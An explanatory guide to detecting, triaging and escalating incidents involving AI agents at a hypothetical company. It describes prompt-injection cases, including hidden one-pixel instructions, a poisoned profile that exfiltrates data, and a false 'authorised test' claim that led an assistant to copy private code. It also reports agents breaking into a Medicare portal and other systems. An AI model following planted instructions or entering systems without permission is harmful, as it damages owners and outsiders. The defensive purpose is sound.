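An anomaly band is the range in which a measurement should normally fall. CloudWatch, the AWS monitoring service, can compute one for most measurements. AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection* explains that CloudWatch checks up to two weeks of past values for a trend and for hourly, daily and weekly patterns, then predicts a range for each moment. A busy Monday morning therefore gets a higher range than a Sunday night.

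The customer sets the width of the band in standard deviations, a measure of how far values typically lie from their average. The AWS default is two. A wider band raises fewer false alarms but misses more small changes. The customer also chooses whether to raise an alert for values above the band, below it or both. A drop can matter too, because a coding agent whose calls through the AWS MCP Server fall to zero may have switched to the shell, where its actions are harder to recognise.

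AWS also gives a simpler formula that customers can write themselves. Its example uses the last 60 minutes of data, ending one minute ago, so that the newest value isn't compared with itself:

```
upper edge = median + 3 × standard deviation
lower edge = median − 3 × standard deviation, but never below 0
```

Suppose Pellworth's support agent has looked up a median of 20 customer records a minute over the past hour, with a standard deviation of 4. A band of three standard deviations either side of the median runs from 8 to 32, so 35 lookups in a minute would raise an alert and 30 wouldn't.

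The formula works much less well for the storage agent, which does nothing for hours and then deletes many backups at once. After an idle hour the median and standard deviation are both zero, so the first deletion of any ordinary clean-up raises an alert. A worse problem is that the alert can clear before a burst ends. The 340 deletions run at a steady 34 a minute and soon fill enough of the 60-minute window to push up the standard deviation. By the ninth minute the upper edge has reached about 35, so the alert clears while the agent is still deleting.

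CloudWatch's built-in model adjusts for measurements that are sparse or come in bursts, and may do better. Pellworth should test whichever method it chooses by replaying the 340 deletions. It could also count deletions per clean-up instead of per minute and compare each clean-up with earlier ones, which avoids the idle hours.

### How many alerts are real

Precision is the share of alerts that point to a real incident. It can be very low even when a rule seldom makes a mistake, because incidents are much rarer than normal behaviour. Axelsson made this argument about software that detects break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits the software's usefulness more than its ability to spot intrusions does.

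Here is the calculation for one rule on one Pellworth agent. All four inputs are assumptions, chosen to be plausible and easy to work with:

- The rule checks the agent once an hour.
- When nothing is wrong, a check has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm.
- The agent has one real incident in 1,000 days, and the incident affects one check.
- The rule detects 90% of incidents.

In 1,000 days the rule makes 24,000 checks. One of them falls during an incident, which yields 0.9 real alerts on average. The other 23,999 yield about 24 false alarms. Of roughly 24.9 alerts, 0.9 are real, so the precision is about 3.6%. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared, expresses the same calculation in general form:

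```
p = chance that a check falls in an incident    1/24,000
d = chance of an alert if there is an incident  0.9
f = chance of an alert if there is none         0.001

precision = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))  =  3.6%
```

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change | Precision |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6% |
| The rule detects every incident | 4.0% |
| Incidents are ten times as common | 27% |
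| The rule checks once a day | 47% |
| The false-alarm chance is 1 in 100,000 | 79% |
| The false-alarm chance is 2.3% | 0.2% |

Reducing false alarms helps a great deal, while better detection hardly helps. Axelsson (1999) calculated that, under his own assumptions, the false-alarm rate needed to be about 1 in 100,000. Checking once a day also helps, but it can be too slow, since the accounting agent spent $50,000 in less than an hour.

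The last row shows how often the default band might raise a false alarm. If an agent's measurements followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of normal values would lie above a band of two standard deviations, and about 0.13% above a band of three. Agents' measurements often don't follow a bell curve, so the real rates could be quite different. Still, a team that keeps the default and checks every hour should expect a false alarm every couple of days from each measurement it tracks.

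Requiring two rules to agree before raising an alert would increase precision to about 97% and lower detection to 81% if each rule had the error rates assumed above and their errors were independent. But the errors usually aren't independent. A busy month-end raises an accounting agent's spending, calls and data use at once, so rules based on those measurements would tend to go wrong together. Pairing a spending rule with an unrelated sign, such as a request from an unfamiliar network address, should work better.

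A precision of 3.6% may still be acceptable for one agent. It means a false alarm about every six weeks. If each takes fifteen minutes to check, the team spends six hours on false alarms over 1,000 days and has a 90% chance of catching the incident. Most companies would accept that to avoid a $50,000 bill, although the hours increase in proportion to the number of agents.

The calculation doesn't apply to every threshold. An alert for stopping the logs is far less likely to be a false alarm than one from an anomaly band, because the storage agent has no normal reason to stop them. It therefore deserves a faster response.

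### New agents and unreliable baselines

A new agent has no past behaviour to compare with. AWS's *Create Anomaly Detection Alarm* says a new band can take up to three hours to appear and the model can take up to two weeks to train. Forbidden-action rules and fixed limits work from the first minute, so a new agent should start with those. Pellworth can set the limits low at first and raise them as it learns what the work requires. It can also use a similar agent's baseline, or run the new agent in the test account, though test work may be lighter than live work.

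Two weeks, or 336 hourly checks, is also too short to tell how often the rule will raise a false alarm. By a statistical rule of thumb, if none of *n* independent checks raised a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 336 checks that is 0.9%, nine times the rate in the precision calculation. Supporting a claim of 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks without a false alarm, or about four months.

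A second problem is that the agent may already have been misbehaving while the model was training. Suppose the support agent had been reading twice as many customer records as it needed since its first day. That excess would fall within the band, and Pellworth would get an alert if someone fixed the agent and the number fell. Isolated bad values also cause problems because they widen the band, as a user points out in the forum thread *What time period does AWS anomaly detection train on?*. AWS lets customers exclude chosen periods from training, but they have to know which periods were bad. Before relying on the band, someone should compare the agent's activity in the first two weeks with its written purpose.

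The band also changes over time. AWS explains that CloudWatch switches to a model trained on the most recent data whenever that model performs better. This helps if the company's business grows, but an agent whose behaviour worsens a little each week may never leave its band. A fixed limit is a useful backstop because it doesn't adapt. Pellworth could also save the figures from one reviewed week and compare the agent's current figures with them every month.

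Replacing the language model behind an agent can immediately change the agent's normal behaviour. A new model might check each backup twice before deleting it, which doubles the number of calls and makes the agent safer, or it might skip the check and make fewer calls. Someone looking only at the call count would think the first agent had got worse and the second had improved. After a while CloudWatch would retrain on the new behaviour and the alerts would stop, even if nobody had decided that the behaviour was acceptable.

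Pellworth can treat a new model like any other change to a live system. Before the switch, it runs the old and new versions on the same test tasks and compares their measurements. For the storage agent, a good test task would include a billing backup with a misleading name, to see whether the new model leaves it alone. Pellworth then records the model version with each measurement, excludes the old model's data from the new baseline, and keeps the same forbidden actions and fixed limits. AWS also suggests scoring the quality of an agent's work, for example whether it chose the right tools and finished the task, because a sudden drop in scores can appear before calls or spending look unusual.

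## Sorting agent events by cause and consequence

A responder who opens an alert knows which threshold the agent crossed, but not why it did so or how much it matters. A loosely worded instruction, a hidden instruction, a bug, a thief or a security test could have caused Pellworth's 340 deletions, and the first CloudTrail records might look much the same in every case. The responder needs to know the cause to decide what to repair, and the consequence to decide how soon to act. Recording the two separately helps, as in Microsoft's incident template for agents, which has one field for category and another for severity.

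### Five causes

A software fault is an error in the agent program or one of its tools. An agent exceeds its task when the model, working from genuine instructions, does something those instructions or its written limits don't cover. In manipulation, text the agent reads steers it towards someone else's aim. With stolen credentials, someone else sends the requests. An authorised test is an exercise the company approved in advance.

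| Cause | Evidence for it | Evidence that excludes it | First question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault | The same call repeats with the same values, often after an error | The tools worked correctly and each call followed from the last | What failed or changed just before this began? |
| Agent exceeds its task | The trace leads from a genuine instruction to an action outside the agent's limits | Someone else's text asked for the action, or the agent never sent the request | What did the person ask for? |
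| Manipulation by input | A document, web page or message asked for the action or named its target | A complete copy of the input contains no such text | What had the agent read? |
| Stolen credentials | Requests are missing from the trace, or come from an unfamiliar address | Every request matches a step in a trace that nobody has altered | Did our agent send this? |
| Authorised test | A record from before the event names the role, target and time | No such record exists, or the activity goes beyond it | Who approved this, and for what? |

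Manipulation is the hardest cause to rule out, because the responder needs everything the model received, in its original form. In one security test, Mandiant hid an instruction in a one-pixel image. A person looking at the page would have seen nothing, but the model read the text. In another, Mandiant stored a malicious prompt in a user's profile, and the agent emailed private data to the testers each time that user logged in. A responder who checks only what the agent read in the last few minutes could miss the second case.

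Someone using stolen credentials often tries things that don't fit the agent's job. In AWS's example of credentials taken from a web server, the thief tried three things that Pellworth's storage agent has no reason to do. The thief first tried to create a user called `adm1n`, which AWS refused. Six minutes later, the thief signed in to the AWS website with a browser, and about 80 minutes after that began looking up AI models in a different region (a separate group of data centres).

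AWS also recommends checking the `invokedBy` field, which it fills in only when one of its own services makes the request. The field is missing in the example, which confirms that the thief used the credentials directly. But a coding agent that runs shell commands also calls AWS directly, so a missing field isn't evidence of theft there, and the responder has to compare the requests with the trace.

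Some events have two causes. The accounting agent that spent $50,000 apparently encountered a corrupted value, which is a software fault, and then kept trying, though no sensible reading of its task required that. Pellworth would record both causes, because repairing the tool alone would leave an agent that doesn't stop when it should.

The five causes also don't cover cases where an employee deliberately tells an agent to do harm. Such a case looks like an agent exceeding its task until someone reads the instruction and sees that the agent did what the employee asked. Pellworth should then handle it as a case about the employee.

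### A scale for consequence

Pellworth scores each event from 1 to 3 on three measures.

| Measure | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Someone can undo it within an hour | Undoing it takes longer or has a deadline | It is permanent, and the loss is more than the owner would accept |
| Data exposed, changed or lost | None, or only public or test data | Internal data | Personal data, trade secrets, passwords or keys |
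| Reach | One account | Another company account, or one known customer | Many customers, or an unknown outside party |

The event's score is the highest of the three, plus one if the harm is continuing or the responder can't tell. The result runs from 1 to 4:

- 4: stop the agent first, then look for the cause.
- 3: investigate immediately.
- 2: investigate the same day.
- 1: record it for a weekly review.

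An event's severity is its highest impact score, as in OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025), which scores several kinds of impact from 1 to 4. An average would hide serious harm. The 340 deletions stayed within one account, so they score 1 for reach, but the loss of the billing data is permanent, which makes the severity 3, or 4 while the agent is still deleting.

Whether the harm is continuing is not scored separately. If it were, the highest-score rule would rank an agent that keeps rereading public web pages alongside one that had destroyed the billing data.

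Reversibility takes the longest to work out during an incident, so the team should assess it beforehand. Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026) suggests listing every tool an agent can use and whether its actions can be undone. A change to a database row is usually reversible, a transfer of money may be reversible for a while, and a sent email is not reversible. The team should update the list when a provider changes its service. For example, deleting a volume through Railway's API went from a 3 to a 2 when Railway introduced its 48-hour delay.

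Some events do no harm themselves but make later harm possible. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, separates "enablers", such as gaining wider permissions or lasting access, from "outcomes", such as data theft and fraud. Pellworth scores an enabler by what someone could do with it. Otherwise a new administrator key would score 1 until someone used it.

### Why urgency follows consequence

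Finding the cause can take hours, and the harm usually grows at the same rate whatever the cause is. The storage agent deletes 34 backups a minute whether the cause is a bug or a hidden instruction. OWASP's example target for the most severe incidents is to begin containment within 15 minutes. At 34 a minute, the agent could delete 510 backups in that time, more than it actually deleted in total.

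Stopping an agent can make sense even when the alert is probably false. Suppose, using invented figures, that stopping the storage agent unnecessarily costs $300 in delayed work, and that stopping it in time would save billing data worth $100,000.

```
break-even chance of real harm   $300 / $100,000     =  0.3%
precision of the example rule                           3.6%
expected saving from a stop      3.6% × $100,000     =  $3,600
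```

The example rule from the previous section is wrong about 96% of the time, but acting on it immediately is still worthwhile here because an unnecessary stop costs little. For an agent that handles live payments, an unnecessary stop might cost $20,000. The break-even chance is then 20%, which is higher than the rule's roughly 4% chance of being right, so the responder should investigate before stopping the agent. Pellworth therefore adds the cost of a stop to each agent's record.

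Legal deadlines are another reason not to wait until the cause is known. Kovrr points out that several reporting rules count the hours from when a company becomes aware of an incident, not from when it confirms what happened.

The cause does affect which kind of stop will work. Halting the agent program does not stop a thief who has copied its credentials, so while the cause is unknown, the responder should both halt the program and revoke the role's access. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) calls for forensic copies before containment. That is good practice for an event that scores 2, but at 34 deletions a minute, the responder should revoke the role's access before making copies.

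### The triage rules

The responder works through the rules in order and stops at the first cause that fits.

1. Score the consequence. Where a fact is missing, use the highest score that the logs leave open. If the total is 4, cut off the agent, unless its record lists a stop as too costly, and then continue.
2. Look for a test record from before the event. If the role, target and time all match, and the person who approved the test confirms it, the cause is an authorised test.
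3. Compare the requests in CloudTrail with the agent's trace. If some are missing and no script that the agent ran explains them, assume stolen credentials. Score the event again by everything the role can reach.
4. Read what the agent read, including stored memory and the raw contents of files. If someone else's text asked for the action, the cause is manipulation.
5. Look for errors and repeated calls. If a tool or the program failed first, the cause is a software fault.
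6. Compare the action with the person's instruction and the agent's written limits. If it went beyond either, the agent exceeded its task.
7. If the logs for any step are missing, record the cause as unknown and keep the causes that nobody has excluded.

The test record comes early because checking it takes a minute. Stolen credentials come next because the thief may still be active after the agent has stopped. Rule 7 will apply often in companies that haven't prepared. In slides for a NIST workshop, AWS (2026) observes that customers often lack prompt logs and records of agents' decisions, and that this evidence doesn't exist unless someone collected it before the incident. Missing logs can also point to tampering. AWS's *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads* lists deleting the settings for prompt logging as one sign of it.

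### Three events

**Repeated access denials.** Pellworth's support agent tries to open an invoice 60 times in four minutes, and AWS refuses each time. No data has leaked, but customers aren't getting answers, so the score is 1 plus 1. There is no test record. The trace contains all 60 attempts, which are identical, and nothing the agent read mentions the invoice store. An engineer moved the invoices that morning without updating the role's permissions, so the cause is a software fault that someone can fix that day.

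If the 60 refusals had been for different actions, such as creating users and reading passwords, and the trace contained none of them, rule 3 would point to stolen credentials. The responder should then search for requests that succeeded. In the AWS example, the thief moved on to the AI models after the refusal because the stolen role had access to them.

**A bulk read by a permitted agent.** A data-analysis agent starts reading customer records at 02:10. By the time the alert arrives, it has read 48,000, compared with about 500 on a normal day. Its role allows this, but the records contain home addresses, and nobody knows yet whether the data has left the company. The event scores 4, and the responder cuts off the agent.

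The trace accounts for every read. A manager asked for average delivery times by region, the agent read nothing from outside, and no tool failed. The agent exceeded its task by loading full customer records when the delivery table would have been enough. Network logs show that nothing left the account, which lowers the score to 1. The unnecessary stop delayed one report until morning.

A deployment agent creates a long-term access key for an administrator. Whoever holds the key can read and delete live data, and the responder can't tell yet whether anyone is using the key, so the score is 4. The responder stops the agent and also disables the key, which would otherwise keep working.

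The trace contains the request to create the key. Just before that request, the agent downloaded a software package whose setup guide included an instruction for AI tools to create an administrator key and save it in a shared file. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a similar method, in which an attacker puts an instruction in a project's read-me file and waits for a coding agent to follow it. The cause is manipulation, and the next step is to search CloudTrail for any use of the key.

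### Mandiant's repository exercise

These events are invented to suit the rules. A harder test comes from Mandiant's security testers, who targeted a company's internal AI assistant that managed code repositories and the systems that build and release software. According to Help Net Security, the testers told the assistant that this was an authorised security test, and it then copied sensitive private repositories to an outside GitHub account. The company's network rules allowed the transfer because GitHub was an approved domain.

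This event scores a 3 on the scale because trade secrets have gone to an outside party and the company can't get them back. It scores a 4 while the assistant is still copying, or while the responder can't tell whether it has stopped. A responder can only score it this way if a log identifies the account that received the code.

| Log | What it would probably contain |
|---|---|
| CloudTrail | Nothing about the transfer, because copying code to GitHub isn't a request to AWS |
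| Network log by domain | A connection to GitHub, which is normal for this assistant, and perhaps an unusually large upload |
| The company's own GitHub log | Copies of private repositories, but not their arrival in someone else's account |
| Agent trace | The conversation, the repositories copied and the full address of the destination |

The agent trace is the best source if it records the full values of each tool call. The company could then raise an alert whenever the assistant sends code to an account that isn't on a list of the company's own accounts. A network filter that reads full addresses could do the same, but it would have to decrypt the traffic. Help Net Security says defenders should collect data including calls between applications, access to sensitive assets and outgoing network traffic. A log of outgoing traffic that records only the domain would meet that recommendation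 but wouldn't show that the code went to an outside account.

Rule 2 is risky here because the trace would include the claim that this was an authorised test, and a hurried responder might accept it and close the alert. The claim was true, since the testers were working for Mandiant, but a real attacker could write the same thing. Responders can confirm it only with the company's own test record and the person who approved the test.

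Without a test record, the responder continues to rule 3. The requests match the trace, and the testers had supplied their own token for the outside account, so a search for misuse of the company's credentials might find nothing. Rule 4 then gives the right answer, manipulation. The rules work here only if the company keeps the trace. Responders should still follow up on an event labeled as a test, because the weakness that the testers found is real.

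### What an agent's own explanation is worth

Nobody can determine the assistant's intent by asking it why it copied the repositories. The model writes its answer after the event, from whatever text is in its context, so the answer isn't a record of what led to the action. If a planted text misled the model about the task, it can distort the explanation too. The repository assistant would probably have said that it was helping with an authorised test.

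Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and that timing makes it better evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists this reasoning among the useful information missing from public incident reports. But the reasoning is still the model's output, and it may leave out the factor that decided the model's choice.

The objection is right about explanations, but it barely affects the triage rules, which depend on test records, logged requests, the text the agent read, errors and written limits rather than on the agent's intent. An explanation can still save time. If the deployment agent mentions a setup guide, the responder knows which file to open first.

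The cause of an event can depend on the intent of whoever wrote the text the agent read. Suppose a storage agent finds a maintenance note that reads "remove anything without a label" and deletes the unlabeled billing backups. If an engineer wrote the note years ago for colleagues, nobody manipulated the agent, and it exceeded its task by treating the note as an order. If an outsider planted the note last week, the cause is manipulation. The agent's reasoning could be identical in both cases, so the responder has to find out who wrote the note and when.

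Pellworth can also test whether a text affected what an agent did. A single rerun is weak evidence, so the team could run the deployment agent 20 times with the setup guide and 20 times without it, in an isolated account and with the same model version. If the agent creates a key in 14 runs with the guide and in none without it, the guide almost certainly made key creation more likely. By the rule of thumb used for baselines, the true rate without the guide could still be as high as 15%, but that is far below the 70% observed with it.

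### How the published categories differ

Published lists of incident types divide incidents in different ways. AWS's methodology has seven elements: access, infrastructure changes, AI changes, data store changes, invocation, private data and agency. These are places to look for evidence rather than causes, and one incident can involve all seven. OWASP asks responders to decide whether an event is an attack or a malfunction. The Coalition for Secure AI uses five domains: data, model, deployment, infrastructure and user interaction. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from a NIST workshop, proposes two categories, "AI under attack" and "misuse or malfunction".

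None of these lists uses the five causes, so the matches below are approximate.

| Cause | AWS | OWASP | Coalition for Secure AI | Raunak and Cihon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault | No close match | Malfunction | No close match in the five domains | Misuse or malfunction |
| Agent exceeds its task | Agency | Malfunction | Deployment, "Rogue Agentic AI" | Misuse or malfunction |
| Manipulation by input | Invocation | Attack | Deployment, prompt injection | AI under attack |
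| Stolen credentials | Access | Ordinary cyber compromise | Infrastructure, unauthorised access | AI under attack, if the AI system is affected |
| Authorised test | None | None | None | None |

The lists differ most in how they classify an agent that goes wrong without an attacker. OWASP counts this as an AI incident, but its detailed response guidance covers only attacks on AI systems, their supply chains and outside model providers. The Coalition for Secure AI puts it in the same domain as prompt injection, although the two need different repairs. Its summary also contains a second list of incident types, with a heading for performance failures that the five domains lack. Raunak and Cihon separate attacks from malfunctions most clearly, and NIST plans separate work on each. This separation suits later analysis, but in the first hour a responder often can't tell which category applies.

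Kovrr, which sells AI governance software, avoids the problem by sorting incidents by impact instead of cause. Knowing the impact helps a team decide whom to call, but the team still needs to know the cause to prevent a repeat. Kovrr's examples of incidents without an intruder also include an agent redirected by a retrieved document, whereas Raunak and Cihon classify prompt injection as an attack.

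The term "rogue agent" can also mean different things. The Coalition for Secure AI uses it for an agent that takes unexpected actions, such as closing a curtain when the user types "thanks". In OWASP's separate list of risks for agents, as summarised in Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, it means a compromised or malicious agent that may collude with others or copy itself. If a responder writes only "rogue agent" in a report, a colleague could start looking for an attacker when there isn't one.

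The industry may not have a common standard soon. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, is still developing a proposed framework for reporting agent incidents. Until the industry agrees on terms, Pellworth can use its own five causes internally and add the outside category when it shares a report.

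## Escalation paths and decision authority

An analyst who finds the storage agent deleting backups might tell the storage team about it, ask them whether the deletions are normal, or hand them the decision to stop the agent. People call all of these escalation, but they have different effects:

- **Notifying** someone gives them information. The analyst keeps the decision and doesn't wait for a reply.
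- **Asking for help** brings in knowledge or labour, but the analyst still decides.
- **Transferring a decision** makes someone else responsible for it, once they have accepted.

Transfers easily go wrong. If the analyst writes "the storage agent is deleting a lot, can you look?", she may think she has handed over the decision while the storage lead thinks she is keeping him informed. Pellworth therefore uses a fixed form for transfers. This one goes to the incident commander, the person in charge of the whole response:

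```
Decision:     stop the refund agent?
Cost of stop: about $20,000
Harm so far:  45 refunds to one bank account, still continuing
Who decides:  incident commander, by 02:25
If no reply:  the analyst stops the agent at 02:25
```

Until the commander accepts, the decision still belongs to the analyst.

### A path with time limits

Microsoft advises reducing active harm within the first hour of an AI incident, then extending the fixes over the next 24 hours. An hour is too long when an agent can finish its deletions in ten minutes, so Pellworth sets shorter limits. The times and amounts below are invented, and another company's would depend on its staff and its agents.

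| Who | Trigger | Time limit | Powers | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule | An agent crosses a threshold that Pellworth has linked to a stop | Seconds after the record arrives | Only the stops that Pellworth approved in advance for that agent | The alert goes to the analyst, whether or not the stop worked |
| On-call analyst | An urgent alert | 5 minutes | Save the logs; stop an agent if that costs up to $1,000 | The commander gets the call |
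| Agent owner | A stop would cost $1,000 to $10,000, or the analyst can't tell whether the activity is normal | 5 minutes | Explain the task; accept a cost of up to $10,000 for their own agent | The decision goes to the commander |
| Incident commander | A stop would cost $10,000 to $100,000, several teams are involved, or an earlier step got no answer | 10 minutes | Stop any agent within that cost; call in staff | A deputy gets the call at the same time; if neither answers, the analyst may stop the agent |
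| Legal and executive staff | The event may affect an outsider or personal data, or a stop would cost over $100,000 | 15 minutes for a stop, one hour for an outside notice | Accept any cost; approve notices | The commander decides on the stop and sends a standard first notice |

The last column gives the default action if nobody answers the phone, so that a missed call doesn't leave an agent running. Pellworth's default is to stop the agent, but a company should choose a different default for any agent that could do more harm by stopping suddenly than by continuing.

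If the analyst, the owner and the commander each take the full time allowed, 20 minutes pass before anyone decides. For an event that scores 4, the analyst therefore calls the owner and the commander at the same time, which reduces the longest wait to 15 minutes.

An agent's owner can approve stopping it but can't veto a stop. Owners are the best people to ask because they know what the agent was supposed to do, but they may have written the instruction that caused the problem, and their team's work suffers if the agent stops. If the owner objects to stopping an agent whose event scores 3 or 4, the commander decides.

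### Approval by business impact

The dollar limits follow advice from Robert Saul, who manages the AWS team that helps customers respond to security incidents. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (2025), he recommends setting approval authority by business impact as well as technical severity. He says customers often improvise containment during an incident, and that stopping an agent can corrupt the work that depends on it and do more damage than the attacker.

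Saul wants companies to settle four things for each AI system in advance: what it does for the business, how to contain it, how much each option would harm the business, and who has the authority to accept that harm. Security staff, machine-learning engineers and business owners should check the answers together and then rehearse them. NIST hosts his slides, but the advice comes from AWS, and he gives no figures to support it.

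The title slide is dated 14 May 2025, but every slide has a 2026 copyright line. The year on the title slide is most likely a typo, though AWS may have reissued an older presentation.

At Pellworth, severity determines how soon someone must act, and the cost of stopping the agent determines who can approve it. The storage agent's deletions score 4 for severity, but stopping it costs about $300, so the analyst can do it without approval. The refund agent might score only 3, but stopping it costs $20,000, so the commander decides. If authority depended on severity alone, Pellworth might wake an executive to approve stopping the storage agent and let a new analyst halt every refund.

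Asking for approval takes time, and Pellworth can estimate how much time it has. At best, approval saves the cost of an unnecessary stop. Once the expected loss from waiting reaches that amount, there is no point in waiting any longer:

```
longest wait = cost of stop / (chance of real harm × loss per minute)

storage agent   $300 / (3.6% × $10,000)      =  0.8 minutes
refund agent    $20,000 / (50% × $2,000)     =  20 minutes
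```

The storage figures use the example rule's precision and assume that the $100,000 of billing data is deleted at an even rate over ten minutes. The refund figures are invented. Nobody can get approval in 50 seconds, so the analyst or an automatic rule needs the authority to stop the storage agent. With the refund agent, there is enough time to call the commander. The chance of real harm is usually a rough guess, and the time limit is sensitive to it. At 25% instead of 50%, the refund agent's limit would be 40 minutes.

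### Escalating before there is harm

Cost and severity scores can miss events that have done little damage so far. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need international attention and applies them to ten incidents. Five met the bar for escalation, two qualified for a lower-level alert, and three were discarded. The researchers tested their own framework on incidents they had selected, so the results are weak evidence of how well a company's internal path would work. Some of the framework's design features are still useful to Pellworth.

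People escalate any event on a short list as soon as they see it. Gomez and colleagues took this idea from the World Health Organization, whose rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Pellworth's list includes an agent creating an administrator key and an agent entering someone else's system without permission.

Gomez and colleagues also group incidents that share a root cause, as EU rules for financial firms require. If five Pellworth agents each delete 40 backups because of the same faulty tool, they delete 200 in total, but an analyst who closes each case separately would never call the commander because no single agent exceeded the limit of 50.

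The criteria also cover near misses. One of the ten incidents was an exposed database on a platform for agents, which did limited harm but could have done much more if someone had exploited it. Pellworth sends a near miss like that to the agent's owner the next working day, because it isn't urgent enough to wake anyone.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines during an internal test. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian government body, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

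According to OpenAI's email in those documents, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

Most reports date the breach to 18 June, while the documents put it at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia. Both dates can be right, because it was still 18 June in the United States. The table uses Australian dates.

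| Delay | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Breach, 19 June | OpenAI has a record of it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| Notification | OpenAI's record | Email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Reading | Email arrives | Security staff see it, 11 September | 35 and a half hours |
| Containment | Staff see the email | Portal goes offline, 15 September | About 4 days |

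A better escalation path wouldn't have shortened the first delay, because nobody at OpenAI knew about the breach. The company found it in a review of past agent activity, which it began after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. Services Australia hadn't noticed it either. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

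The 29 days were a failure of escalation. Kwon told the inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said staff had seen it as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. The investigation produced a useful finding about patient records, but OpenAI could have sent a first notice in August saying it was still checking this. Meanwhile, the portal stayed online with a weakness that someone else could have found.

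Kwon said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". The company now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet. He said this had let it alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. It isn't clear whether the 48 hours ran from the hack or from its discovery. If they ran from the hack, the comparable figure for Medicare is 83 days.

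OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The agency's security team spent the next working days confirming the weakness and rated the incident "low" in impact. The prime minister's office and the government's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email.

The rating was defensible on technical grounds, and ministers later called the impact minor. But an AI agent had broken into a government system, the first known case in Australia, and the political consequences were much larger than the technical ones. Pellworth's scale would also underrate the event, probably scoring it 2 for internal data and one known outsider. For this reason, Pellworth's list for immediate escalation includes entering someone else's system.

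On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government hasn't released the full review, and that the federal police have neither received a formal report of a crime nor opened a criminal investigation. Most public evidence about OpenAI's internal decisions therefore still comes from OpenAI.

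### When an event leaves the company

If a Pellworth agent gets into a supplier's system, the supplier should hear about it first. Pellworth sends the notice as soon as it has credible evidence, even if it doesn't yet know the cause. The notice includes the time, the system, what the agent did, what Pellworth doesn't know and when the next update will come. Someone also phones a named person at the supplier and asks for confirmation, because an email to a shared inbox may sit unread, as OpenAI's did.

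The cloud provider's role is mainly to help. Saul's team at AWS supports customers around the clock, but only with the part of security that customers are responsible for. Pellworth should call if it suspects stolen credentials or can't stop an agent with its own tools. It should still be prepared to decide what to shut down, since AWS doesn't know which agents the business depends on.

Pellworth contacts the model provider when neither the model's instructions nor the text it read explains what it did. The provider may have seen similar behaviour with other customers, and Pellworth can see the harm in its own systems. Legal staff check what Pellworth can share with the provider, because the prompts may contain customers' personal data.

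The rules for reporting an incident to regulators depend on the country, the industry and the data involved. If an agent exposes customers' home addresses, the usual privacy rules apply even though no person chose to expose them. Pellworth's lawyers keep a dated list of each country's reporting deadlines, because a deadline copied from an old playbook may be out of date.

AI-specific laws may not require companies to report an event like the Medicare breach. Gomez and colleagues found that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, mostly require reporting only after actual harm. Some of SB 53's thresholds are very high, such as more than $1 billion in property damage or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. A company that reports only events that meet a legal definition could therefore stay silent about an agent that broke into someone else's server.

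Australia's planned rules don't yet give companies a deadline. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that companies will have to say immediately when a model acts out of control. But Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the recommendation, which is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) confirms that the published recommendations create no new duty and set no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

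OpenAI has set voluntary targets for publishing incidents, but not for warning those affected. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, it aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those that may require notifying a third party, have no fixed limit. A company that copies this framework needs a separate, shorter limit for warning those affected.

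The wording of the trigger also matters. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki site in the spring but didn't disclose it because it didn't consider the episode a security incident. Pellworth's analysts instead ask whether the agent did anything in someone else's system without permission. They can usually answer that from the logs without debating definitions.

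### Blame and the cost of too many calls

Microsoft advises companies to make escalation safe for the person who escalates. It argues that a late escalation can do great harm while an unnecessary one does little, so people should expect early warnings and not punish them. Similarly, Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules require investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame.

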